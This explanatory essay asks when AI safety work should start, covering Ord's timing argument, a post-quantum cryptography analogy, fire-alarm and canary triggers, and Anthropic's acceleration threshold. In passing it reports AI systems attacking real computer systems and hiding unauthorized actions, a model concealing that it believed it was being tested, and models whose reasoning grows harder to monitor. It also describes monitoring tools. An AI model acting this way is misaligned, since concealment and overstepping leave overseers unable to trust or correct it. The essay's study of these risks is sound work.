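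Agar may well be right that agents begin clumsy, but we still wouldn't know how many years they stay clumsy. His remedy also depends on people noticing the fault. Battery engineers can measure a car's range, but a machine that has learned to behave well only when watched may pass every test. His conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests. He opposes delaying AI research because it could help with problems such as cancer, and he thinks it is good that some people are concerned about superintelligence, though he likens this to concern about an alien invasion. Someone could accept all of this and still fund early safety research.

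Other critics say that fear of distant machines draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Ng named lost jobs as the nearer problem, and Jordan objects to superintelligence dominating public debate. They have a point about public debate, because news coverage and legislative time are limited. The objection is weaker against a small research field, especially when the same work addresses both present and future harms. For example, a method for detecting when an AI agent deletes another team's files without reporting it is useful today, and might later detect more harmful behavior.

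### The case for starting early

Bensinger's 2015 reply to Brooks, written for MIRI, doesn't depend on AI being near. He argues that learning human-level AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe human-level AI were 250 years away. In that example, people who started today would still finish 50 years late, and every year of waiting would add to the delay.

The numbers are invented, but Bensinger has a reason for thinking that safety takes longer. He quotes the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who says that research on a new capability usually comes before research on securing it. Inventors are not interested in securing something until they know it is possible, and companies tend to underinvest in security because it only makes a product work as it should and brings in no revenue. Fisher's observation also gives some support to Hanson, because some of the delay may be unavoidable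 if security researchers usually need to see a capability before they can protect it.

Bensinger's second argument is that the date is uncertain and preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. Preparing too early leaves people with a system that is safer than it needed to be, while preparing too late leaves them with one that isn't safe enough. This is a good argument for doing something early, but not for any particular kind of preparation.

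The philosopher Toby Ord took up that question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* in July 2014, four months before Noë and Brooks wrote. He considers work on dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He agrees with Hanson that people see distant problems poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. Somebody who spent a decade on AI safety might later find that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done at the time could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, which is the assumption under which waiting was the better choice in the example above.

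But he didn't conclude that everyone should wait, because four other considerations favour early work:

- Course setting: if people are heading in the wrong direction, they lose less by finding out early.
- Self-improvement: skills and better organisation are more useful the longer people have them.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting others early on could lead to a hundred extra hours of work later.
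- Serial depth: builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, and some research has to happen in stages too.

Ord was least sure about the last of these, since the business examples he knew of suggested delays of only a couple of years. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and attracting people, and leaving most research on specific dangers until later. He allowed for some of that research early on, to find out whether a danger was real or to win the respect of other academics.

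Experts surveyed at the time saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so Ord assumed a timeline of 25 to 35 years. The decade he set aside for groundwork has passed, and the expected dates have moved closer. By his reasoning, the balance of effort should already have shifted towards direct work on the danger.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in 1980. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Hanson argues from the first half of this dilemma and Bensinger from the second. Collingridge advised making early decisions that were easy to reverse, so that people would lose little if the decisions were wrong.

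### A test case from cryptography

Bensinger named post-quantum cryptography as an area where early work had proved useful. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer could solve some of these problems quickly. No such computer existed, and nobody knew when one would. Post-quantum cryptography relies on other problems that ought to be hard for quantum computers too.

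NIST, the US standards institute, asked for proposals for quantum-resistant encryption in December 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order moved the deadline for federal agencies to install them from 2035 to 2030. Even if every agency meets the new deadline, the change will have taken about 14 years from the call for proposals.

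Some of the danger also starts before anyone can break the encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a National Security Agency (NSA) advisory warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a message has to stay secret for S years, its senders need the new encryption S years before the old encryption fails. Preparation must therefore begin L + S years before that failure, so a 14-year lead time becomes 24 years for secrets that have to last a decade.

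On 2 December 2026, the NSA issued its advisory telling the operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up their move to the new post-quantum standards. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone else to do the same. Three days later, a statement that Anthropic (2026) issued with OpenAI gave part of the reason, which was unexpected. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption now in use. They did not say which algorithms were affected, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

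If NIST had waited for this announcement before asking for proposals, the same process would have produced its first standards in August 2034. Urgency would surely have shortened the process, but people would have been choosing new mathematics in a hurry. Instead, standards are ready to install because cryptographers prepared for quantum computers, and their work turned out to protect against discoveries made with AI too.

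Not everyone hurried, however, even though standards were ready. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, and they now aim for the first half of 2027 only because of these discoveries. If companies that know unusually well what AI can do had planned to finish that late, Fisher is probably right that people put off security work until somebody demonstrates the danger.

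The same year also showed how early solutions can fail. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In November the company shared results about lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie two of NIST's new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the new attack needs a quantum computer and would take far more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far from practical. But the attack also means that longer keys would add much less security against quantum computers than experts had believed. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

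CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because the old systems would be much easier for a quantum computer to break. It also advises organisations to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace any one scheme quickly. This is very close to Collingridge's advice to people who have to choose before they know enough, which is to make the choice easy to change.

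Preparing cryptography for quantum computers resembles preparing for dangerous AI mostly in its timing. In both cases the date of the danger is unknown, the work has stages that can't all happen at once, and companies have reasons to delay. The work itself is less similar. Shor had described the exact method of attack long before anyone could carry it out, and mathematicians could try to break each proposed defence as soon as it appeared. In 2014, AI safety researchers had no design for a dangerous machine and nothing comparable to test their ideas on. Hanson could reasonably cite cryptography in support of his view, since the useful early work there was on a concrete problem. Cryptography is therefore good evidence for starting early once researchers can describe a danger precisely enough to test defences against it, but much weaker evidence for starting before that.

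### What has early AI safety work delivered?

Interpretability, the attempt to find out what happens inside an AI model, is one of the longer-running kinds of AI safety research. Anthropic's interpretability team set out to understand models completely by breaking them into parts people could make sense of and working out how those parts produce behaviour. This has proved difficult. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

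Two leading teams have turned away from the most ambitious version of their early plan. This is what we would expect if Ord is right about nearsightedness, and it counts in favour of waiting. But the early work also trained people to study the inside of a model, and Anthropic needed them. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. A company that began training such investigators only after the first incident would have had nobody ready to investigate it.

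One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. As a model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model to interpret them:

1. The first copy turns a list of activations into a written description.
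2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, which is possible only if the description carries much of the information in the numbers.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. When they used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Agar's plan of gradual correction would miss this kind of hidden fault without such a tool.

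This result still partly supports Agar, because progress in AI did supply part of the solution, as he predicted. The tool consists of language models, so nobody could have built it in 2014 or 2016. But the same progress has weakened another method of control that developers have relied on, which is reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

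Whether control is keeping up depends on which of these changes is faster, which nobody has measured. Anthropic already monitors its models in everyday use with tools that translate activations into words, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Preparation is unfinished by that standard, yet companies already sell agents that can complete a week's work.

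## Can the first sign of agency serve as the alarm?

The first sign of agency would make a poor alarm because people disagree about what it looks like, and dangerous machines could arrive before it does. Other warning signs are better but still hard to use. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met one of its own safety thresholds, based on forecasts because the evidence from its current models was inconclusive.

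A trigger is a sign that people agree in advance will make them start or step up precautions. Suppose a town decides to evacuate whenever the river reaches three metres at a gauge upstream. Anyone can read the gauge. The council chose the mark in dry weather, before anybody had a reason to argue for a higher one. The water takes six hours to reach the town, and evacuation takes four. When the river reaches the mark, buses set off. A trigger for dangerous AI likewise has to be observable, agreed on beforehand, early enough to leave time to respond, and tied to a definite action.

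### The amoeba and the lizard

It is hard to tell whether a machine has met Noë's amoeba standard because it includes awareness, for which researchers have no accepted test. They also don't agree on what counts as agency, so two people who accept Noë's claim could disagree today about whether coding agents already meet the standard.

The alarm's timing is a bigger problem, because machines could become dangerous without ever having a stake in their own survival, as an amoeba does. The advice to "start worrying" also doesn't specify what anyone should do.

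Brooks's lizard would be somewhat easier to observe, though he never offered it as a trigger. Biologists can watch a lizard hunt, hide and find its way back to its burrow, and engineers could set a robot the same tasks. But this test would be a useful alarm only if machines acquired abilities in roughly the same order as animals did, and they haven't. AI agents can complete programming work that would take an expert a week, while robots still struggle with most physical tasks. A system could therefore take over AI research without ever gaining a lizard's physical abilities.

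Anyone who proposes to wait for a sign before worrying has to name one that works as a warning, though it may seem unfair to hold a passing remark about amoebas to that standard.

### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky doubts that any such sign will come in time. He starts from an experiment that psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. If three such students acted independently, all three would fail to respond less than 2% of the time (0.25³ ≈ 0.016). But five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

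Yudkowsky's explanation is that people in a group fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so they can all leave without embarrassment. He argues that there will be no such signal for human-level AI, and that people who see the danger will keep looking at one another and seeing calm faces.

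Yudkowsky's historical examples concern people who were about to succeed. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. He argues that if even these people could not foresee their own success, outsiders are unlikely to reach a consensus in time.

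He also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they suggested putting away dishes without breaking them and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short questions that require common sense, like the one about the car and the parking space that a prize-winning program failed in 2015. The prediction about Winograd schemas held for two years, but by the end of 2019 language models were scoring about 90%.

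Wright and Fermi are selected cases, however. In a MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a reader objected that AI has had the opposite problem, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. The two examples show that experts can miss something close at hand, but not how often they do. They still count against a plan to wait until experts are worried.

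Events since 2017 partly support Yudkowsky. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, from a fire alarm, an achievement that people widely agree means human-level AI is near. People have proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as fire alarms. AI has now managed all of them to some degree, and none persuaded most people that human-level AI was near.

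Katja Grace, who led the large surveys of AI researchers, replied to Yudkowsky in 2021 in *Beyond fire alarms*. She argued that people usually come to act on a danger without an alarm, as evidence builds up, a few people speak, others check what they said, and concern gradually becomes respectable. For example, two chemists published the theory that spray-can gases were destroying the ozone layer in 1974, and the United States banned most sprays containing those gases in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica.

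Grace's account fits the recent history of AI better. In 2014, many researchers found concern about superintelligence embarrassing, but by September 2026 two Turing Award winners were warning about an intelligence explosion alongside scientists from the leading companies. No single event caused this change, although ChatGPT probably did more than any other. But Yudkowsky was worried about time. Opinion about spray cans took four years to change, and it may take much longer to change where more money is at stake. The reason to agree on a trigger beforehand is that gradual change is slow and leaves open which precautions to take and when.

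### Canaries

In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed some warning signs in an article for MIT Technology Review. He called them canaries, after the birds whose deaths warned miners of bad air. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post summarising the article, lists four. Etzioni excluded the full Turing test because a machine that passed it would already be at human level, too late for a warning.

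| Canary | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI formulates its own learning problems | Partly met. AI agents can design and run experiments, but when METR asked models to invent new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful |
| Fully self-driving cars | Met in parts of some cities, where Waymo carries passengers without a driver, but not on every kind of road |
| AI doctors | Partly met. AI can question patients in writing and suggest diagnoses, but it does not do a doctor's whole job |
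| Limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas | Met |

People normally decide what a learning program should predict, which data it should learn from and how to score its answers. Etzioni's first canary is a machine that does all this for itself, which he thought would be a real step towards human-level AI.

His proposal improves on the amoeba in two ways. People can watch for most of the canaries, and he said that when one collapsed, people should design reliable off-switches and decide what AI must never do. He expected ample time for this. He did not say how many canaries had to collapse, or how completely, so in 2026 people can disagree about whether one or three have collapsed.

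Models were already scoring close to people on the Winograd test when Etzioni proposed it as a canary. According to a comment on *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence…”*, the best score had risen from 63% to 71% at once, against about 92% for people, and models scoring around 90% had followed within the year, shortly before the article appeared. Another comment helps to explain why so few people were alarmed. A test with a narrow, fixed format is easier to train for than the ability it represents, so a high score may mean less than its proposer expected. This is a serious problem for any trigger based on a test score, because people can always decide afterwards that the test was too easy.

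The forum post supports Etzioni on one point. Companies could not put driverless cars and AI doctors into wide use without solving some safety problems, so people would have learned something about control by the time those canaries collapsed. The post also notes that whether the solutions would work on much more capable systems is a separate question.

Etzioni chose his canaries himself. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a method for choosing them:

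1. Ask experts which abilities AI would need before it could have a particular large effect on society.
2. Have the experts draw a diagram together, with an arrow from each ability to any other that depends on it.
3. Look for abilities with many outgoing arrows. Progress on one of these could unlock several others, so it is a good candidate for a canary.

Suppose the feared outcome is AI that does all AI research. Experts might list the abilities this requires: running experiments, writing code, noticing one's own mistakes, choosing what to investigate and managing a project for months. If they think choosing what to investigate and managing a project both depend on noticing mistakes, and that neither helps much with anything else on the list, then noticing mistakes is a better canary than managing a project. It should come earlier, and other abilities may follow it quickly.

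The method deals directly with the problem of timing, and it makes people agree on the signs before they appear. But it depends on experts knowing which abilities require which others. Many of them would once have drawn animal-like movement as a prerequisite for mathematical reasoning, yet AI learned the mathematics first. Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on threats to democracy and on progress towards human-level AI, and they still call it a prototype in the 2024 reprint of *Artificial Canaries*. They want early warnings to give the public time to influence how governments handle a technology, but the method can't commit anybody to act on those warnings.

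### When the gauge stops working

Company safety policies do make that connection, at least on paper. A company lists levels of ability in advance and says which precautions it will take when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, in September 2023. The current version took effect on 8 July 2026.

Such a policy needs a way to tell whether a model has reached the level. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. By then Opus 4.6 was scoring so close to the maximum on most of the company's automatic tests that they could no longer rule much out, and Anthropic turned instead to a survey of 16 of its staff.

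METR reviewed that part of the report in May and judged that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how badly people answer questions of this kind. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of 16 people one answer is 6% of the total. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had answered "no", as many as 17% of the whole staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

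METR also found that Anthropic had asked whether AI could take over research completely but had overlooked that it might greatly speed up research well before then.

METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. Anthropic therefore could not have shown in February that nothing would go wrong, although nothing did. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed, and the July policy does cover a speed-up short of full automation.

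Better tests would help, but models quickly become too capable for them to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for the results to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, the model's developer.

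### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Progress towards an intelligence explosion might show up in the pace of a company's research before it showed up in any one model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the July policy tries to detect this. Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years' worth of progress in one year.

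The doubling must meet several conditions. Anthropic compares the new pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest progress it has sustained without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that just bought twice as many computers would not qualify. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

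Comparing progress with the fastest earlier period, rather than the average, makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a company's score on some index rose by an average of 10 points a year before AI helped much, rose by 12 in the best of those years, and now rises by 19. That is 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best year. Two honest analysts using the same graph could therefore disagree about how close the company is to the threshold.

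They did disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by that date. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it hadn't. The next day, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it, based on METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

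Anthropic's own position changed within 15 days, and investors could follow it in the papers for the company's share offering:

- On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a passage quoted by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.
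- On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

A day before the last of these, the company had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

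Cotra was therefore right that the threshold had been met if the pace Anthropic had observed already qualified, and four days early if it didn't. The company's determination doesn't settle the question, because it is based on what the company expects.

Allowing expectations in the policy was sensible because they give an earlier warning than test scores. Scores measure finished models, so a faster trend shows up in them only after the research that caused it. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to say so, and at a doubled pace a company makes nearly eight months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a score. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

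### What happens when the trigger fires

Anthropic's plans for this stage mostly involve monitoring itself more closely. In what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, it would record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, regularly check whether its models behave as intended, and report its progress to outside reviewers. These are sensible responses to the danger that people lose track of what AI is doing inside the company.

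Anthropic aimed to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system's results with the outsiders' results on the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Preparing in advance like this shortens the lead time, so a late alarm does less damage.

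None of these measures requires the company to slow down. The policy's more demanding recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that rivals will win if Anthropic does not achieve it. On that reading, the company would be acting against its own plan if it treated the threshold as a reason to stop.

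The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, condemned Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the signatories included Steven Pinker, who had dismissed stories of AI takeover as projections of male psychology. Evidently, someone can doubt that machines will want to dominate anyone and still object to a company racing to automate its own research.

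Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that AI development should slow down but thinks stopping it is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes laws including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

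Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait hopelessly inadequate. Over the six generations of models he uses as an illustration, the waits would add up to 84 days. That is too short for most safety research, though it might be long enough to find an obvious fault in a new model before that model helps design the next one. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small step. One advantage over the acceleration threshold is that the wait starts when a model finishes training, so nobody has to agree on how fast research is going or whether the model has agency.
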